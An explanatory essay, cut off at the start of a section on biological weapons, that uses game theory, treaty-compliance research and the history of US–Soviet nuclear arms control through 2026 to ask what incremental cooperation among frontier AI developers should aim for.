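# What incremental cooperation among AI developers should aim for

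## What incremental cooperation is and why its end point matters

Incremental cooperation among AI developers grows by small steps, each of which the parties can accept without agreeing on the next. A developer here is a company or state that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Two companies might test each other's models, a larger group might sign voluntary safety pledges, or two governments might open a hotline for AI incidents. Steps like these leave everyone free to keep building. Most supporters hope the steps will lead to something stronger, but they seldom say what.

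Rival AI developers would all be safer if each tested its systems thoroughly and held back the ones that failed. But testing takes time and money, and a developer that takes care alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Each therefore has a reason to skimp on safety, even one that would gladly take care if it could count on the others to do the same.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, gave the first full statement of this problem for AI companies. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race one another to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability law and the market already hold drug companies to a minimum standard. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, regulators can hardly do so either,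 and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. Their argument assumes that being first brings some advantage, and they concede that it may not, since a company that comes second can profit from the leader's research. They also point out that companies can agree on a minimum standard of safety and still compete on everything else.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

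Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between taking care and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. If B does not race, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B not to race does not help, because if A believes it, A learns only that it can get 5 by racing.

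The payoff from racing alone could fall from 5 to 2, for example because the lone racer is quite likely to lose control of what it builds.

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to take care if B does, and prefers to race only if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay in position. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both take care and one where both race, and which one the players reach depends on how confident each is that the other will take care. If A puts probability p on B taking care, then care is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should take care when p is above one half.

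Much of the dispute about AI races is over which payoff table fits. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is an assurance game. They accept the premise of those who want to race, that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and argue that three dangers follow from it. Rivals would have cause to attack the project before it was complete. Its builders might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a great power. If they kept control, they could overrule their own country's institutions. In the paper's illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the probability p that its rival will do the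 same is above one ninth (about 11 per cent), since 10p then exceeds 2p + (1 − p). On this basis, they argue that inspection could suffice even if it were far from perfect.

The 11 per cent figure is only as reliable as the 10 per cent figure. Katzke and Futerman give an example with the opposite result. A government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build it if the government does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of the rival building superintelligence below 10 per cent, which a statement of good intentions probably would not do.

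Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start instead from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination when rivals can steal a model or sabotage the project. Racing and restraint are now both worth 3 against a restrained rival, but against a racing rival, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. On these payoffs, a developer with any doubt that the other side will hold back does better to race. The argument therefore depends heavily on their further claim that restraint on one side makes racing on the other less likely.

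Askell and colleagues leave the payoffs open, which makes their version handier for judging actual steps. Let a be a developer's payoff when both take care, b when it takes care alone, c when it races alone, and d when both race. Taking care pays when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

So five things can help: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse outcome when everyone races. A cooperative step helps only if it shifts at least one of them. Trust is the easiest to work on but the least reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the advantage of racing is 1 + p, so it grows with trust. A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline or data exchange, that reduces suspicion without limiting anyone's capabilities. Such a measure can therefore help a great deal in an assurance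 game but not at all, by itself, in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

### Target states

A target state is the lasting arrangement that the parties mean to reach by a series of cooperative steps. There are four main candidates for AI:

- **Shared evaluation:** outside assessors test every developer's frontier models against rules from a common standards body.
- **An agreed pace:** developers practise pacing, which means that they deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up (a later section works through a model of two firms doing this).
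- **A limit on compute:** governments cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI models, often counting it in arithmetic operations (FLOP).
- **A joint project:** rivals merge their most advanced work into a single effort under shared control.

Shared evaluation can vary in strength. The standards body may be a self-regulatory body, which an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. It may have a government backstop, a public authority that can act if the body fails. Its assessors may visit occasionally or be embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

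One reason to settle on a target is that a step can be good in itself and still lead to a bad end point. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt government rules. For example, the leading AI developers might adopt a weak testing code, and legislators might then consider the matter settled and drop a stronger bill. The code would make models a little safer but remove the pressure that would have made them much safer. Someone who compares the code only with having no code will miss this loss.

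In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask what end state each of four possible futures would lead to. They write that they have seen no credible story of how the future closest to the present, in which governments regulate AI companies lightly, stays stable in the long run. Their reason is that governments will want more control as AI gains military and economic importance. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an eventual international halt to frontier development, so a reader may discount their verdict. The question of the end state still matters whatever one thinks of a halt, because if nobody can describe a stable version of an arrangement, it is at best a stage on the way to another one.

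A serious objection to choosing a target is that nobody can see far enough ahead. For this reason, Askell and colleagues thought detailed long-term prescriptions premature and looked for "robustly desirable" steps, which clearly improve at least one of the five factors and are unlikely to do much harm to the others. This advice has aged reasonably well, but the five factors cover only the developers' incentives towards one another, so a step can improve all five and still take the place of a law. A sensible compromise is to treat the target as a general direction and prefer steps that are useful on the way to several targets. One candidate is what Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development on demand. They argue that governments would find it valuable against terrorism and other threats even if they never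 ordered a halt.

Many supporters of small steps also count on spillover, the process by which cooperation in one area creates pressure for cooperation in others. Whether small steps do grow into large ones is partly a theoretical question and partly a historical one, and later sections cover the history.

### Why repetition helps, and when it stops helping

Developers do not meet only once. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above round after round, and that each follows an unforgiving rule: take care until the other side races, then race for ever. Let x be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. Permanent care is worth 3 + 3x + 3x² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − x). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + x/(1 − x). Care is at least as good as cheating when

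3 ≥ 5(1 − x) + x, that is, when x ≥ 0.5.

The weight x has three parts:

x = (discount factor) × (growth of stakes) × (chance that the contest is still undecided).

The discount factor is what a payoff one round away is worth today. At 0.9, with constant stakes and no danger that the contest will end, x is 0.9. Care is then worth 30 and cheating 14, so cooperation holds easily. If there is also a 50 per cent chance in each round that someone wins outright, x drops to 0.45. Care is then worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, so cooperation fails. The players are as patient as before, but later rounds are less likely to happen. The example also makes cooperation look easier than it is, because it leaves out the prize for winning. If racing raises a developer's own chance of winning, the temptation is larger than 5.

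A round here lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice cheating and respond. Suppose the weight of 0.45 applies to a year. If B can catch A within a month, the weight from one round to the next is the twelfth root of 0.45, or about 0.94, and cooperation is safe again. Quick detection can therefore make up for a short future, up to a point. This is much of the value of verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement.

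Askell and colleagues noted in a 2019 footnote that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a one-shot game. The mechanism for such progress that people now worry about most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems, so that a small lead might become unbeatable within a round or two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would secure its win so easily, since the process also makes it more likely that no human group controls the result. They may be right, but developers act on their own beliefs, and a developer that expects a decisive win soon will give later rounds little weight. An agreement that relies on repetition is therefore easiest to establish early, while the parties still expect a long contest.

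### Starting small

The economist Joel Watson made the formal case for small steps. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) models a partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. The model has an equilibrium in which they start with low stakes, and it is the only one that survives a strict condition on renegotiation. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, adds that starting small lets trustworthy partners cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In describing the project for a research grant, Watson gave the example of arms reductions. If two countries made one huge agreement and one of them cheated, the result would be disastrous for the other. Countries therefore proceed in phases, and one with no interest in long-term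 cooperation may reveal itself by cheating while little is at stake.

However, if the stakes rise quickly, an untrustworthy partner will cooperate until they are high and then betray, as *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) explains. In its model, one side sets the stakes each round, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the other cooperates or betrays; betrayal ends the relationship. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per round at full stakes, with a discount factor of 0.9 as before. Cooperating forever at full stakes is then worth 10. A partner that could gain 8 by betraying at full stakes will stay loyal, and one that could gain 20 will betray sooner or later. At stakes of 0.1, betrayal brings this second partner 2. If the stakes are about to double, it does better to wait, because it can take 0.1 for cooperating now and betray next round for 20 × 0.2 = 4, worth 3.6 today. To make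 it betray at once, the stakes must rise by no more than about 5.5 per cent a round.

Watson's partners choose how fast the stakes grow, but among AI developers the stakes grow with the technology, whether or not trust has kept up. Growing stakes made cooperation easier in the repeated game because an honest developer had more to gain later, but here they also give a dishonest developer a reason to appear honest. A company that plans to stop cooperating at the decisive moment has good reason to keep its small promises until then, so a record of kept promises is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

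Laboratory evidence supports the basic idea, though under easier conditions than AI developers face. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same anonymous partner, for a fixed total stake divided between the two plays. Pairs earned most when about 60 to 67 per cent of the stake was left for the second play. When players could choose the division themselves, they moved towards this range over repeated games, and they gained more from it than players given the same division by a computer. This last result is encouraging for voluntary agreements. But the players knew the total stake and that there would be exactly two plays, whereas AI developers have no comparable knowledge.

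A small step also has to give a developer some temptation to break its promise. Otherwise, keeping the promise reveals very little about the developer.

### Shallow agreements and deep ones

Political scientists have met the same difficulty in studying treaties. By the mid-1990s, a number of them had concluded that states mostly comply with their treaties, with hardly any threat of punishment. They attributed breaches mainly to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the compliance record but disputed the conclusions drawn from it, because states choose treaties they can easily keep. They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which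 has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She finds no more wrong notes in that district and decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that its orchestras had switched to easier music.

An agreement's depth is how far it makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, which Downs and colleagues illustrate with a model of two states that each start from a tariff of 100 per cent. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

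Their evidence comes from arms control and environmental agreements. The SALT interim agreement, the first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but allowed more missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, left room for total weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. A plan to protect the Mediterranean won consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was the most ambitious arms agreement of its time, and it had the most violations. One Japanese battleship weighed nearly twice what Japan had announced.

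Where cooperation deepened and lasted, Downs and colleagues find that enforcement had usually grown with it. World trade is their best example. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, an accused state could block a ruling against it, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When they made much deeper commitments, they created the World Trade Organization, in which retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Oil tankers are an even clearer case. For more than two decades, tankers discharged oil at three to thirty times the legal limit. Compliance became almost perfect after the rules changed to require separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see, and ports gained the power to detain ships without the right certificate, which costs the operator about $20,000 a day.

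Defenders of the cheerful view reply that retaliation is expensive, that it often hurts the innocent along with the violator, and that powerful states can use it only against weaker ones. They add that openness can deter by itself, since a state that expects to be discovered expects to gain less from cheating. The tanker case does not settle the dispute, because the new rule made cheating both easier to see and more expensive. Downs and colleagues admit that their measure of depth is crude, and that several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, although they suspect that the change in the Soviet Union was the main reason for the cuts. They also say that new technology, shifting prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

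The cases are a stronger argument against complacency than against small steps. The trade regime started shallow and became deep over several rounds of negotiation, but its members added enforcement as they went. Nothing in the record suggests that good behaviour under easy rules would have carried over to hard ones. Downs and colleagues also raise the possibility that a few willing states could cooperate deeply by leaving out the unwilling, which is relevant to the order in which members should join. If every AI developer keeps a pledge, the first thing to find out is whether any of them would have acted differently without it.

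### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to put to any arrangement, whether it is a first step or a target state.

1. **Does it reduce danger?** The comparison is with what developers would have done anyway, and also with any stronger rule that the arrangement displaces.

2. **Can the parties verify it?** Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing secrets that matter for security. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on research into arms control, expect this to be hard for AI in general, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI runs through the whole economy. They are more hopeful about superintelligence projects, as long as these need the very largest data centres; if developers learn to spread training over many small sites, inspection gets harder.

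3. **Does it survive a temptation to cheat?** The relevant moment is the worst one, when a developer believes that it is close to winning outright. What counts then is how much it would gain before the others noticed, and what they could still do about it.

4. **Is it useful if progress stops halfway?** Negotiations stall and governments change. A half-finished inspection system still produces information that nobody had before, whereas a compute limit that binds only some developers may simply hand the lead to the others.

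## Nuclear arms control, 1963 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, bargained over nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. No other rivals have taken so many cooperative steps over a dangerous technology, so their record is the best available test of whether one step leads to the next. They first tried to settle almost everything at once with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The plan failed. The small steps began in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to nuclear war.

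| Agreement | Signed | Main content | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 | Direct link between Moscow and Washington | Later modernised |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | No new nuclear powers; talks on disarmament | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Strict limits on missile defences | United States withdrew, 2002 |
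| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Freeze on missile launchers | Expired 1977 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Equal ceilings on missiles and bombers | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew, 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, under its counting rules | Expired 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | No nuclear tests anywhere | Never entered into force |
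| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired 2026 |

### The hotline and the partial test ban

During the Cuban crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, though the agreement limited no weapons. The leaders first made serious use of the link during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. In one, the Americans explained that their carrier aircraft were going to help an American ship under attack. In 1987, the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which later carried the routine notifications that the arms treaties required.

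The test ban was harder to negotiate. Fallout from tests in the atmosphere had alarmed people in many countries, and negotiators had worked since 1958 on a treaty to end all testing. They could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground explosions, which seismometers could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious events in the Soviet Union, and by early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. Khrushchev offered two or three and regarded anything more as spying. In July, the negotiators left underground tests out and finished the treaty in under two weeks. It banned only the explosions that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

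### Osgood's GRIT and Kennedy's moratorium

The year before, the American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a way to start cooperation without negotiating first. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces that it means to reduce tension, then makes a small concession on a date it named in advance. It invites a reply but does not make the concession depend on one. It keeps making concessions for a while even if no reply comes, and takes larger risks only as the other side responds. It keeps enough weapons to deter an attack, and if the other side tries to exploit its restraint, it responds firmly but proportionately.

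GRIT is meant to build the trust that an assurance game requires. A concession builds more trust when a hostile rival would be less likely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival wants to cooperate, and that a cooperative rival would certainly make a given concession. If a hostile rival would make it nine times in ten because it gives up so little by doing so, the observer's confidence that its rival wants to cooperate should rise only to about 32 per cent. If a hostile rival would make it one time in five, that confidence should rise to about 68 per cent.

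In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere so long as other states also refrained. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated the following months as a trial of a strategy like Osgood's. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said that he would stop building strategic bombers. The two countries signed the hotline agreement ten days after the speech and the test ban treaty in August. In October, Kennedy approved the sale of surplus wheat to the Soviet Union.

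The order of events fits GRIT well, but each side gave up little. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before and needed time to study the results, and the Soviet bombers were probably on their way out. There were also other reasons for relations to improve. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, and negotiators had already worked on a test ban for five years.

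Other moratoriums had mixed results. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration, which wanted new warheads, carried out more than twenty tests before Gorbachev gave up in February 1987. The best case for GRIT came in the autumn of 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Gorbachev matched him within eight days. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty, but by then they were hardly enemies. Announced concessions seem able to speed up a bargain both sides already want, but there is little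 sign that they make either side want one.

Some unilateral steps are worth taking even if the other side does not reciprocate. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off without orders, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share some AI safety techniques with a rival for the same reasons.

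### Did the partial ban relieve the pressure for a full one?

The two powers tested nuclear weapons more often after the 1963 treaty than before it. By the standard tallies, they carried out about 520 tests up to the end of 1962, or about 29 a year, and nearly 1,180 from 1964 until the last American test in 1992, or about 41 a year. Nearly all the later tests were underground, and the explosions were much smaller on average, but weapons designers could still develop new warheads.

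Critics argue that the treaty removed the one part of the arms race that affected ordinary people's daily lives. Parents who had marched over radioactive strontium in their children's milk had less reason to march over explosions under the Nevada desert. To win over the military chiefs and the Senate, Kennedy also committed to continuing the competition, promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. A ban on all nuclear tests was not ready for signature until 1996.

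Defenders of the ban reply that ending the fallout alone justified the treaty. They add that the ban showed the two governments could sign an arms agreement and keep it, and that more than a hundred states joined within months. The preamble of the later NPT recalls the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests, and non-nuclear states cited that promise for decades.

A full ban was probably not possible in 1963. The two sides' proposals still differed by several inspections a year, and even the partial treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19, would have failed if fifteen supporters had voted against it. So the partial ban is unlikely to have displaced a stronger treaty that year. The critics have a stronger case about the decades afterwards, when governments faced pressure mainly from specialists instead of the angry voters they might otherwise have faced. An AI agreement that covered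 only publicly released models could have a similar effect if it ended the harms people notice while developers continued riskier work inside their own companies.

### From the NPT to the lapsed treaties

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which some proposals for AI take as a model. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. In 1963, Kennedy feared there would be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are now nine. The treaty, alliances and cost all helped keep the number down. The promise not to acquire weapons has held better than the promise to pursue disarmament.

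In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences through the ABM Treaty, because a side with good defences would push the other to build more missiles. The interim agreement they signed with it froze launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. SALT II would have limited such missiles too, but President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments broadly respected its ceilings anyway, until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

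The next treaties went further. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, and START I required large cuts in long-range forces. But the treaties depended on one another. START II, signed in 1993, would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but Russia made its acceptance conditional on the ABM Treaty. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build missile defences, Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II.

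The INF Treaty ended after the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, as its terms provided, and it is uncertain whether continued inspections would have found the missile.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, its signatories built most of a worldwide monitoring network, and only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon from 1999 to 2025. The treaty achieved much of what its supporters wanted without entering into force, but it cannot legally prevent a government that changes its mind from testing.

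### How verification grew

The early treaties limited things that each side could observe from a distance. The dispute over a test ban led the United States to pay for a network of about 120 seismic stations around the world. A week after the partial ban took effect, the United States launched its first satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions in space. By 1972, satellite photographs were good enough to count missile silos and submarines, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried, which is one reason SALT I limited launchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. An AI agreement would need to limit something that, like a missile silo, is large, visible and essential to rivals.

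The 1972 treaties prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. They also created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from both countries met in private to discuss complaints. It settled several in the 1970s. The Americans objected to a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles in tests, and the activity soon stopped. Soviet officials objected to shelters that hid American silos during building work, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. The commission had less success with a large radar that American satellites found in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. They admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Private discussion worked well for clearing up misunderstandings, but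 it could not make a government give up something it had built on purpose.

On-site inspection came late and then spread quickly. In 1986, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors visit military exercises in Europe, as part of a package of confidence-building measures. A year later, under the INF Treaty, it accepted a permanent American inspection team outside one of its missile factories. Under New START, each side could make eighteen short-notice inspections a year, and inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Gorbachev's arrival led the Soviet Union to accept on-site inspection after years of satellite monitoring had failed to do so, although the earlier treaties had given his negotiators definitions and procedures to work with.

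The **Joint Verification Experiment** of 1988 tackled a narrower dispute. In 1974, the two sides had agreed to hold no underground test above 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT). The United States did not ratify the treaty, and in the 1980s it accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Its evidence came from seismic waves, whose magnitude m rises with the yield Y of an explosion roughly as

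m = a + 0.75 log₁₀Y.

The constant a depends on the rock. The ground beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the ground beneath Nevada, so the same explosion measured about 0.35 higher. Using the Nevada formula without a correction would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 440 kilotons. American experts agreed that they needed a correction but disagreed about its size.

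To settle the matter, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, one in Nevada on 17 August and one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the team calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Soviet scientists used a similar method, and both sides recorded the seismic waves for comparison. Each side also gave the other data on five earlier tests. For the explosion in Kazakhstan, the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström calculated a yield of a little over 110 kilotons from the seismic waves alone, close to the measurements taken on site. Their work supported the view that Soviet tests had stayed within the limit, and that the American formula had produced much of the apparent cheating.

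In 1990, the two governments added the new methods to the 1974 treaty and ratified it. Testing was nearly over by then, so inspectors hardly used them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as one that helped later arms control agreements. It did help the 1974 treaty, but the two governments had signed the more intrusive INF Treaty eight months before the first joint explosion. The experiment is most useful as a model for rivals who disagree about a measurement, because the two governments tried the instruments together on a known case and neither had to take the other's word.

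### Treaties or the end of the Cold War?

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. Its updated count for the start of 2026 is 12,187, a fall of 83 per cent. The United States has about 5,042 of these and Russia 5,420, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The paper notes that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit it to current or recent treaties.

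According to declassified figures, the American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 10,979 in 1994. START I took effect only in December 1994, so most of these cuts came from Bush's announcement and the general winding down of the Cold War. While the two sides carried out START I, the American total fell only slightly, to 10,526 in 2001. The Americans took warheads off missiles, as the treaty required, but kept many of them in storage. The total then halved between 2002 and 2009, under a brief 2002 treaty with no inspections of its own. None of these treaties required either country to dismantle warheads.

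On these numbers, Downs and colleagues were probably right that political change in the Soviet Union was the main cause of the deep cuts. But the treaties achieved some things that goodwill might not have. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles before the Cold War ended. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with nuclear weapons on their territory, including about 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine. A protocol to START I committed all three to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. Without the existing treaties, diplomats would have had to invent a legal status for these countries in the middle of a crisis. Inspections also gave each side's military a reason not to plan for the worst about the other, and the treaties made the cuts more orderly and harder to reverse.

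### The end of New START

New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (Council on Foreign Relations, *Nukes Without Limits*). The treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation, and the two countries stopped exchanging data on their forces. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits and give notice of missile launches.

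In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that his government never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In Abu Dhabi, officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but Washington did not. A few days later, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

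The American government wanted a broader treaty that would include China and cover Russia's short-range weapons, which New START left out. No treaty has ever limited those weapons, though the two presidents had cut them in 1991 without inspections. China replied, as it had for years, that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that if Washington made China's participation a precondition, there might be no limits at all.

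In August 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, described six months without arms control and Washington's refusal to hold talks in the current conditions. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration has two sentences on nuclear weapons, which reaffirm that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

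Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries had made a stronger statement in 2022, together with Britain and France. The five have also held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, with no tangible results on disarmament. These talks suggest that dialogue may not lead to limits by itself.

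Meanwhile, both arsenals may start to grow. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects American and Russian deployments to rise. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the long fall in the world total will probably reverse. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. In May, a third consecutive NPT review conference ended without an agreed final document.

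### What carried over and what proved reversible

The methods carried over best from one treaty to the next. INF, START I and New START each had a private commission for complaints, modeled on the 1972 one. New START's negotiators finished in about a year because they could borrow definitions and inspection procedures from START I. The habit of observing limits informally also lasted a long time. PBS's *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire* (2026) described the expiry as the end of more than half a century of caps, but for long periods those caps were not legally binding. The SALT I agreement ran out in 1977, SALT II never took effect, and START I entered into force only in 1994. From 1977 to 1986, the two governments kept broadly to agreed limits without a ratified treaty. Putin offered to do so again in 2025.

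Trust did not build up in the same way. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was enough to stop SALT II, and the war in Ukraine helped to end New START, despite decades of practice in between. New START's inspections ended first, then its data exchange, then its limits, roughly the reverse of the order in which arms control had added them. The partial test ban has outlasted all of these. It requires little of its members, because few of them want to test in the open air and everyone would notice if they did.

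Permanent treaties fared no better than temporary ones. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice. Sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The cuts in deployed warheads are even easier to undo. By Kristensen and colleagues' count, the United States has 1,930 usable warheads in reserve, and it could put some of them back on missiles that now carry fewer than they can hold. Rebuilding the inspections would take longer. The last inspectors went home in March 2020, and each year both countries have fewer officials who have done the job.

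## Biological weapons and ozone: two treaties that began with weak obligations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors, and it still has none. The Vienna Convention of 1985 aimed to protect the ozone layer but did not require its members to cut any of the chemicals that damage it. In 1987, many of the same governments agreed to halve their use of the worst of these chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. Private companies and laboratories do much of the relevant work in both fields, so they are closer comparisons for AI than missile silos are.

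### A ban without inspectors

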